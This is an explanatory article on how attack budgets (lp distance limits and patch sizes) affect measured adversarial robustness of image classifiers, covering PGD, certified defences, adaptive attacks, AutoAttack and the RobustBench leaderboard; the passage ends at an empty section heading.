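# How the Attack Budget Changes Measured Adversarial Robustness: Distance Limits, Patch Sizes and Reporting Across a Range

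## What an attack budget is: distance limits and patch masks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by 0.007. On the scale that the classifier, Google's GoogLeNet, uses for pixel values, that is roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon.

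The attacker there could not change any pixel value by more than 0.007. Some limit like this is necessary, because an attacker who may change anything can replace the panda with a picture of a real gibbon. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if every pixel may move by more than half its range, the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

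The attack budget is the stated limit on what the attacker may change. It is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Tests on images mostly use either a distance limit, which lets the attacker change every pixel but only slightly, or a patch size, which lets the attacker change one small area in any way.

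### Distance limits and norms

A colour image stores each pixel as three numbers (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually receive these numbers divided by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Write x for the original image, x' for the altered one and δ = x' − x for the perturbation, the list of all the changes. A distance limit ε then requires

‖δ‖p ≤ ε

where the bars stand for an ℓp norm, a way of boiling that long list down to one number. Four norms are in common use. The table works them out for an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and so holds 3,072 values.

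| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One value moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length: the square root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | the sum of the sizes of all changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | the number of changed values | 3,072 | 1 |

A faint change to the whole picture can be smaller than a strong change to a few pixels in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, so a value of ε means little without the norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, group ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as limits on dense perturbations, which are spread over the input, and ℓ0 and ℓ1 as limits on sparse ones. They warn that a model that resists dense perturbations may be substantially weaker against sparse ones.

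An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers keep the original scale and write the same limit as ε = 8.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The limit fixes which images the attacker may submit. Finding a damaging one among them is a search problem, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues proposed as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It uses the model's loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model, with weights θ, gives less probability to the correct label y. Engineers train a model by adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

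xᵗ⁺¹ = clip( Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ) )

This example again uses a pixel value of 120, with ε = 8 and a step size α of 2, both on the 0 to 255 scale.

1. Random start. The attacker adds random noise within the limit. Our value might begin at 125.
2. Gradient step. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. The attacker keeps only its sign and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Two such steps could take 125 to 127 and then to 129.
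3. Projection, the Π in the formula. Any value that has left the permitted band returns to the nearest edge, so 129 becomes 128.
4. Clipping. Any value below 0 or above 255 returns to that bound, because no image file can hold it. For a pixel that started at 3, the usable band is 0 to 11 and not −5 to 11.

The attacker repeats the last three operations for a set number of steps. A single step of full length ε, with no random start, is the fast gradient sign method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda.

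Taking the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each value separately, so changing one value by the maximum doesn't reduce how much the others can change. Other norms need a different step. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write PGD for any ℓp norm by replacing the sign with the direction of steepest ascent for that norm. For ℓ2, this is the gradient scaled to unit length, and projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε.

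Badly chosen attack settings can make a weak model look strong. A single PGD run can stall at a poor local maximum, so testers often restart from several random points and count an image as a success for the model only if every run fails. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 points around individual images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, and they took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Still, using more steps and restarts lowered their defended model's accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, from 93.2% (40 steps, one start) to 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts).

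### Patches and patch masks

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of the table "banana" with 97% confidence before the sticker was added, and "toaster" with 99% confidence afterwards.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write such an attack as

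x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where ⊙ multiplies element by element and m is the patch mask, a grid holding 1 where the attacker may paint and 0 elsewhere. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays exactly as it was. Where m is 1 the pixel takes its value from δ, which here is the content of the patch and not an amount added to the picture. The attacker may usually pick any value from 0 to 1 inside the mask, however far it lies from the original. (Some papers, PatchCleanser among them, swap the zeros and ones.)

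Patch pixels that can take "any value" are normally still limited to the range from 0 to 1, because a stored image can't contain values outside it. Karmon and colleagues also tried patches without this limit. Patches built to work across many images produced the attacker's chosen label on 89% of test images without the limit and on 74.1% with it.

Authors give patch size as a side length in pixels or as a share of the image. Karmon and colleagues placed a 42-pixel square on 299-pixel images, covering about 2% of each image, the same share as a 32-pixel square on a 224-pixel image. In attacks on object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find, patch size may instead scale with the box. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the patch's edge at a constant times the box's diagonal.

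The difficulty of the attacker's job depends on the patch's size, where it can be placed and how general it must be. In many tests the attacker may choose the position, and a 32-pixel square fits into a 224-pixel image in 37,249 places. When Karmon and colleagues optimised a patch for one image and one position, shifting it by a single pixel restored the original label. Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that works anywhere, so they optimised theirs over random images, positions, rotations and scales. According to Karmon and colleagues, that sticker had to cover about 10% of the image to work in about 90% of conditions.

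PGD needs little change to run inside a mask. The attacker computes the gradient as before, discards the entries outside the mask, takes the step and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. There is no projection step because there is no ε-band to return to. Steps can also be larger. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on certifying images against patches, uses a close relative of PGD with 80 random starts, 150 iterations from each and a step size of 0.05. One such step exceeds the entire 8/255 limit, but it takes 20 to move a pixel inside a patch from 0 to 1.

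A tester can impose both limits at once, with x' = x + m ⊙ δ and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Brown and colleagues did something similar for camouflaged patches, which had to stay within ε of a chosen starting picture. A software tutorial, SecML-Torch's *Adversarial Patch Attacks*, combines a limit of 0.8 with a mask of 20 by 120 pixels over a car's number plate, and the classifier misclassifies the car. However, the attack takes ten steps of 0.01 with no random start, so no value can change by more than 0.1 and the limit of 0.8 has no effect.

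### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the attacks tried at a given budget. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no attack within the budget can change the model's correct label.

The quantity everyone would like to know is a fourth one: the share of inputs on which no permitted change whatever causes an error. Checking every possibility is hopeless. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 settings, and the count of permitted images runs to about 3,780 digits. Testers therefore search, and a search is informative in one direction only. One wrong label proves that the model fails on that image, while a failed search leaves open that a better one would have succeeded. Robust accuracy is thus an upper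 bound on true robustness and certified accuracy a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robustness ≤ robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

In the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues, the upper bound on robust accuracy fell as the attack took more steps. Their defended model had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the budget fixed at ε = 8, the same model's robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

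The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a defended model with 60.0% of traffic-sign images certified and 85.7% accuracy under actual patches. If these figures are taken at face value, the model's true robustness could be anywhere between them. Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate covers only the test images checked and proves nothing about new ones.

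### Defences and adaptive attacks

Five kinds of defence matter for what follows.

- Adversarial training feeds the model attacked images as it learns, usually ones made by PGD at a single distance limit, so that the weights come to minimise the worst loss the attack can find.
- Input cleaning alters the image before it reaches the model; local gradient smoothing, for example, suppresses areas where neighbouring pixel values change abruptly, as they tend to inside a patch.
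- Patch detection uses a separate model to locate the patch so that the defender can remove it.
- Feature clipping caps the strength of the signals inside the network, which keeps a small patch from outweighing the rest of the picture.
- Certified masking lays covering masks (the defender's blocks, not the attacker's patch mask) over the image in turn, so that at least one hides the whole patch, and compares the resulting labels.

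*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is the best-known version of certified masking. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reached 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image.

The other four have no proof in their usual form, and their measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack is adaptive, meaning that it takes the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is constructed after the defence is fully specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is restricted only by the threat model. The attacker has more information but the same budget.

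Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, measured how much an attack improves when it takes the defense into account. With local gradient smoothing as the defense, ImageNet accuracy under a 42-pixel patch was 78% when the attack did not account for the smoothing, and fell to 14% when they included the smoothing step in the gradient calculation. Digital watermarking, another method of cleaning the image, contains an operation with no usable gradient. They ran that operation as normal but calculated the gradient as if it left the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy from 56% to 13%.

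A defence can still be weak even if its designers tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, mostly with simpler attacks than the designers had used. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* that adaptive attacks largely get past existing patch defences, though less so when the defence is complex or random. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust in its survey of defences, but adds that it lowers clean accuracy, scales poorly to large models and does not carry over from one threat model to another.

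## Why a larger budget weakens a defence

If a model keeps the right label on a photograph under every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, it also keeps the label under every change of up to 4/255, because the larger limit already allows all of those changes. But a model that withstands every change up to 4/255 may still fail at 5/255. Since raising the limit never makes an unsafe image safe, a fixed model's true robustness can only stay the same or fall as the limit grows.

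### When one budget contains another

Any attack allowed under a smaller limit is also allowed under a larger one, whatever the model or the data, but the argument requires the same model at both limits. A defender who retrains for 8/255, or enlarges the covering masks to suit a larger patch, has built a different model, which may do better at 8/255 than the old one did at 4/255. The argument also assumes the best possible attack. A real attack can do worse at a larger limit if its search misses changes that would have worked, and Carlini and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

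Limits in different norms sometimes nest too. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) notes that the ℓ∞ size of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ2 size, which never exceeds its ℓ1 size. At the same ε, the ℓ∞ limit therefore allows the most perturbations and the ℓ1 limit the fewest. In practice, testers use different numbers for different norms, and the limits no longer nest. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 satisfies an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 but breaks an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, and changing a single value by 0.5 does the reverse. A defence that withstands every attack within one of these limits may therefore still fail within the other.

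A larger patch allows every attack that a smaller one does if the smaller mask lies inside the larger one and the attacker may leave pixels unchanged. An attacker with an 8×8 mask can then copy any 5×5 attack by repainting 25 pixels and leaving the other 39 as they were. This still holds when the attacker chooses the patch's position, since every 5×5 square in a 32×32 image lies inside some 8×8 square. A 1×30 strip has less than half the area of an 8×8 square but doesn't fit inside it, so a model could resist the square and fail against the strip. A printed sticker can't leave pixels unchanged, because it hides whatever lies beneath it. Neither can a patch that has to work on many images, because no single pattern can match the original pixels of them all. In these cases a larger patch will usually still help the attacker, but it isn't guaranteed to.

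### How fast robustness falls

Nesting means that robustness cannot rise as the budget grows, but how fast it falls depends on how far each image lies from the nearest error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this distance the local robust radius. True robustness at ε is the share of images that the model labels correctly and whose radius exceeds ε, so the loss between 4/255 and 8/255 is the share whose radius falls between those values. If many images have similar radii, the curve drops sharply. Göpfert and colleagues built an extreme case in which every point lies at ℓ2 distance 1 from the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes, so the error rate jumps from zero to one when the ℓ2 limit reaches 1. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the same points lie at various distances from the boundary, so the error rate climbs in steps.

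Nobody can compute these radii exactly for a large network, but the gradient gives an estimate. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of input values. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as the budget allows. Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker follows the gradient's sign, as in PGD, so each term becomes ε|gᵢ| and the total is ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 limit the best perturbation points along the gradient and the total is ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit the attacker has a fixed sum of changes to hand out and does best to spend it all on the most sensitive value, for a total of ε‖g‖∞. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule:

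rise in loss ≈ ε‖g‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. The gradient is fixed for a given image and model, so to a first approximation the damage grows in proportion to ε.

Inside a patch mask, the attacker does best to set a value xᵢ to 1 where the gradient is positive and to 0 where it is negative:

rise in loss ≈ sum over the mask of max( gᵢ(1 − xᵢ), −gᵢxᵢ )

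*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves the equivalent formula for repainting one pixel, summed over its colour channels. Each channel's contribution depends on how far its value can still move in the direction of its gradient. A value already at 1 with a positive gradient contributes nothing, while a mid-grey value contributes half the size of its gradient, whatever the sign. If the gradient is spread evenly over the image, the total grows in proportion to the patch's area, so doubling the side of a square patch quadruples the damage. An attacker who can choose the patch's position will look for the one where the sum is largest.

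### A linear example

Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x + b and gives the correct label when the score is positive. It has 3,072 inputs, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The score is 0.9 on an image whose pixels are all mid-grey (0.5). The attacker lowers the score by decreasing the inputs with positive weights and increasing those with negative weights.

| Budget | Values the attacker may change | Largest change to each | Removed from the score | Score left |
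|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 3,072 | 0.0157 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | 3,072 | 0.0314 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| 5×5 patch | 75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| 8×8 patch | 192 | 0.5 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

Each entry in the fourth column is the number of values multiplied by the change to each value and by 0.01. For example, the 64 pixels in the 8×8 patch hold 192 values, and 192 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.96. The prediction holds at 4/255 and against the 5×5 patch, but fails at 8/255 and against the 8×8 patch.

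An attack can succeed once its budget exceeds the image's distance to the decision boundary. Göpfert and colleagues show that, for a linear boundary, this distance is the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The weights here have an ℓ1 norm of 30.72, so the image's ℓ∞ radius is 0.9 / 30.72 = 0.0293, or about 7.5/255. The ℓ2 radius is 1.62 and the ℓ1 radius is 90. Each repainted pixel lowers the score by 0.015, so the attacker must repaint 60 pixels, which an 8×8 patch (64 pixels) allows but a 7×7 patch (49 pixels) does not.

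Göpfert and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve. They add that when the decision boundary is curved, the curve's shape can differ considerably between norms, so linear models are a poor guide to robustness in general.

### Where the linear picture fails

The first-order estimate is exact for a linear model, because the gradient is the same everywhere, but only approximate for a deep network, where the gradient changes as the image moves. An appendix to *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that, for an ℓ∞ attack, the true worst case lies within (β/2)·d·ε² of this estimate, where β measures how quickly the gradient can change. Doubling ε doubles the estimate and quadruples the bound on its error.

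The estimate works well at very small limits. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of regularisation, and found that the average gradient size predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever training method they used. Their attacks in that test moved each value by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255. This is about a sixth of the 8/255 limit, so the result provides little evidence of how well the estimate works at 8/255.

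Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces, and they devised a way to find every piece that a straight line through the input space crosses. They found many pieces on the line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart, more than in a random direction. The gradient at the starting image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. They conclude that this falsifies the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Their evidence rules out a constant gradient, but the attacked images in the test had still changed label. The gradient's sign was evidently good enough to find an error, even though its size was a poor guide to how much the score would change.

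*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports on a ResNet-50 image classifier fine-tuned on single-step attacks, which rely entirely on the gradient at the starting image. At a limit of 6/255, its accuracy against 50 steps of PGD was only 0.08%. Carlini and colleagues explain that a model trained this way can learn to mask its gradient, so that the gradient near an image points in a useless direction while other images that the model misclassifies remain nearby.

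The formula is even less accurate for patches, because a change of 0.5 is sixteen times as large as one of 8/255. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* therefore uses the gradient to suggest which pixels to change and the actual loss to decide which changes to keep. Nesting holds no matter how curved the model is, so the formula's errors affect only the predicted speed of the decline.

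### Size, dimension and volume

A common explanation for the decline is that a larger budget gives the attacker more space to explore. This can mean larger changes to each value, more values to change, or a greater volume of permitted images. Raising a distance limit increases the volume and the size of the changes, while enlarging a patch increases the number of values the attacker can change.

In the first-order estimate, the damage from an attack is proportional to the budget ε. It also depends on the input dimension d, because small changes to many inputs add up. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a linear model. If its n weights have average size m, an ℓ∞ attack can shift the output by εmn, which grows with n even though no input value changes by more than ε. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate for neural networks, where the initial weights are usually set smaller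 when there are more inputs, to keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer. They prove that, with weights set this way, the damage grows with the square root of d in most common architectures before training begins.

To test whether the pattern survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained separate networks on each size. The enlarged images contain no new information, and clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients still grew with the square root of d, roughly eightfold from the smallest images to the largest. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

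Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that in a random convolutional network, one gradient step from an input x of dimension d usually reaches an input with a different label at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. A linear step can work in a nonlinear network because the gradient changes little over that distance. With high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. A step of that length against the gradient therefore lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. The theorem covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't establish whether the same is true after training.

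Some theorems attribute the effect of dimension to the data instead. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) considers points spread evenly through a d-dimensional cube, with a flat boundary between two classes. Even a classifier that makes no clean errors has a robust error of at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With 3,072 dimensions, this lower bound is 67% at ε = 4/255 and 92% at ε = 8/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that real images aren't distributed this way, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and more so at higher resolution. They attribute the effect to the classifiers. In a 12-class version of ImageNet, adversarial training on 256-pixel images gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than training on shrunken copies, so high resolution isn't harmful in itself.

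All of these results vary the size of the whole input. A patch budget leaves the input alone and varies how many of its values the attacker controls, which is closer to what Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They ran PGD on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while letting it change only a random subset of k out of n values. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, success depended almost entirely on one quantity,

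ε · (k/n)^(1/q)

with q as before. For ℓ∞ this is simply ε times the share of free values, so an attacker who controls half the values needs twice the limit to do equally well. The linear example agrees: 8/255 on a random half of the inputs removes 0.48, the same as 4/255 on all of them. Success fell substantially only once the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. An 8×8 patch covers 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, but its pixels are adjacent and the attacker can often choose where they go, so a rule for random subsets may understate the danger.

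*Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) explains why an attack's effect depends on which values it changes as well as how many. Under an ℓ2 limit, the effect depends on how much of the gradient lies within the directions that the attacker controls. A random set of k directions out of d captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, so 1% of the directions gives about 10% of the effect. Well-chosen directions capture far more, and directions at right angles to the gradient capture nothing. The paper cites SimBA, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, which succeeded over 98% of the time on ImageNet while changing as few as 1,665 of about 150,000 values. By the same reasoning, a large patch over a part of the image that the model barely uses may do less damage than a small one over a part it relies on.

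A larger limit also gives an attacker more independent directions to use. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) counts the perpendicular directions that each raise the loss by a set amount γ within an ℓ2 limit ε. To first order the count is about (ε‖g‖₂/γ)², where g is the gradient of the loss, so doubling the limit quadruples the number of directions. In the linear example, one such direction flips the label at an ℓ2 limit of 1.74, and four do at 3.48. A defence that blocks only one direction may therefore hold at the smaller limit and fail at the larger one.

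An attacker needs only one permitted image that the model gets wrong, so the volume of the permitted region does not by itself determine whether an attack can succeed. Doubling an ℓ∞ limit on a CIFAR-10 image multiplies that volume by 2^3,072 but only doubles the damage in the linear example. With 8-bit pixel values, a limit of 4/255 allows about 10^2,931 versions of the example image, and none of them changes the model's label. The 8×8 patch allows far fewer versions, about 10^462, including at least one that the model gets wrong.

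That one image may also be extremely rare. At 8/255, the worst perturbation in the example lowers the score by 0.96. If the attacker moved every value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by about 0.017. Random draws would find an error less than once in 10^500 tries, but a single gradient step finds one.

Defenders who train on random noise run into the same problem. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel value, then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at the same limit. The network misclassified 86% of the attacked digits when the training noise moved every value by the full amount, and 90% when the amounts varied. Without noise training, the error rate was 89%. Training on attacked digits reduced it to 18%.

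### What the defender must give up

An image is protected at a given budget only if the model gives the right answer on every permitted version of it. For a linear model with weights w, the score must exceed ε‖w‖₁, so doubling the ℓ∞ limit ε doubles the required score. Shrinking all the weights doesn't help because the scores shrink with them, so the defender has to change which inputs the model relies on.

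Göpfert and colleagues discuss an example from Tsipras and colleagues in which robustness to a larger budget requires lower clean accuracy. The first input equals the correct label (+1 or −1) with probability p. The many other inputs are noisy, each with a variance of 1 and an average of only η in the direction of the label. With p = 0.9, η = 0.1 and 3,072 noisy inputs, a classifier that averages the noisy inputs is almost always right on clean data and still scores 99.7% under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. At a limit of 0.2, the attacker can reverse the average of every noisy input, and accuracy falls to practically zero. A classifier that uses only the first input scores 90% at both limits. A defender who wants robustness at 0.2 therefore has to give up nearly ten points of clean accuracy, and someone who tested only at 0.05 would choose the classifier that fails at 0.2.

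Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a shallow linear model cannot stay constant around its training images and still tell them apart, whereas a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that does both. Training may not find such a function, however. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on an even mix of clean and attacked images amounts to penalising the dual norm of the gradient with weight ε/2, so a larger training limit means a stronger penalty. In their experiments, clean accuracy dropped quickly once the penalty passed a certain strength, at which point many successful attacks were still invisible to people. The gradients also remained much larger on test images than on training images, so the protection only partly extended to test images.

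At large enough limits, no training method can make a model robust on every image. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, the attack budget permits changing either one into the image halfway between them once ε reaches D/2. Whatever label the model gives the halfway image, it fails on at least one of the pair. Carlini and colleagues report that the median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar digit of another class is less than 9. At an ℓ2 limit of 4.5, at least half of the digits therefore share a permitted image with a digit that should get a different label. At a limit of 9, the budget permits changing each of these digits into the other digit itself, so a model that keeps the same label over that distance must mislabel a clean image.

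## The case for testing at one standard budget

A defence that scores 60% at 4/255 is not necessarily better than one that scores 50% at 8/255, because robustness tends to fall as the limit grows. A fair comparison needs the same limit for both, and the simplest way to ensure this is for the field to agree on one in advance. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks at one reference budget. The budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness.

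Croce and colleagues worried mainly about weak attacks. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared, and it was often unclear which defences made models more robust and which only defeated the attacks their designers had tried. Fixing the budget doesn't help if every author uses an attack of a different strength, so the benchmark also needed a standard attack.

### How AutoAttack works

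That attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the usual cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted band. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.
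2. APGD with a different loss, run once for each of the nine wrong classes that the model finds most plausible.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, also run against nine classes. It looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and succeeds if that change fits within ε.
4. Square Attack, a random search of up to 5,000 tries that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

The second loss deals with a flaw in cross-entropy. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Suppose there are three classes, and the correct one has a score of 6 against 4 and 1 for the others. Its probability is then about 88%, and the gradient is informative. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no label, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits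 ratio (DLR) is immune to such rescaling:

DLR = −(correct score − best wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the formula gives −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4 before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that targets a chosen wrong class.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of loss or attack. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.5%, while the DLR version reduced it to zero. On another, FAB found no errors, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%.

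Croce and Hein describe the package as parameter-free, although it has settings, such as the 100 steps per run, which they kept the same for every dataset, model and norm. The tester supplies the model, the images and ε, and does not have to search for the step size that breaks a particular defence. The defence's own designers have little reason to search hard for it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, at the budgets those papers had used. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for 48 of the models, and more than ten points lower for 13. For the remaining model, it was within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. They propose AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and do not claim that it is the ultimate attack.

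Croce and colleagues built safeguards into the leaderboard. They exclude models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because no standard attack is reliable against these. They concede that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard. The software warns that a result may be unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The researchers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and they rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

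Under this last rule, a method called MeanSparse ranks second in the CIFAR-10 table. Its score of 75.28% under AutoAttack would put it first, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%.

### What a shared budget makes comparable

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 models for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255. An undefended model came last, with a robust accuracy of zero. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.0%, and the best models from later papers scored 59.5% (2019), 65.9% (2020), 71.1% (2023) and 73.7% (2024). All these models were tested at the same limit, so easier budgets can't explain the rise. No entry came from a paper newer than 2024. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench record was 42.7%.

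In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the 73.7% model and showed another use for a fixed budget. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, always against attacks at 8/255. They then fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size, dataset size and image quality, and used them to find a way to match the previous record with 20% less training compute. The formulas hold only for 8/255, but varying the limit as well would have multiplied the number of training runs.

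A fixed budget also stops authors from picking whichever budget suits them. Croce and Hein attacked a partly random classifier called JEM-10 at two limits. It kept 48.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 9.9% at 8/255. An author who reported only the first number could rank JEM-10 above the Mądry model, which kept 44.0% at 8/255. The designers of JEM-10 reported both limits, but others don't have to. RobustBench adds a note even to entries that use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

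A standard budget gives only partial protection, because designers who know it can tune their defences to do well at exactly that budget. A leaderboard with one budget can't show whether the gains hold at others.

### Judging a defence by its own claim

Adversarial training requires a distance limit to be chosen in advance. If the designers chose 8/255, the argument goes, a failure at 16/255 is no evidence that the defence fails at what it was designed to do. Nicholas Carlini criticised an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences against threats they had not been trained for and for using excessively large perturbations. Croce and colleagues repeat this criticism, and their own leaderboards use the threat models that the submitted models were trained on.

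Xiang and colleagues make a similar point about patches. Choosing the size of PatchCleanser's covering masks requires an estimate of the largest patch, and they compare this to adversarial training, which requires knowing the norm and size of the perturbations. The certificate covers patches up to the estimated size, so it is reasonable to test the claim at that size.

The argument works less well for a defence that isn't designed for a single limit. MMA training, an example Croce and colleagues mention, is meant to give each image as large a margin as that image allows. Its CIFAR-10 model ranks 84th on RobustBench, with 41.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. That ranking uses only one limit, although the method is meant to help across many. Croce and colleagues say that readers should consider such differences in aim when comparing entries.

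### One strong test or many weaker ones

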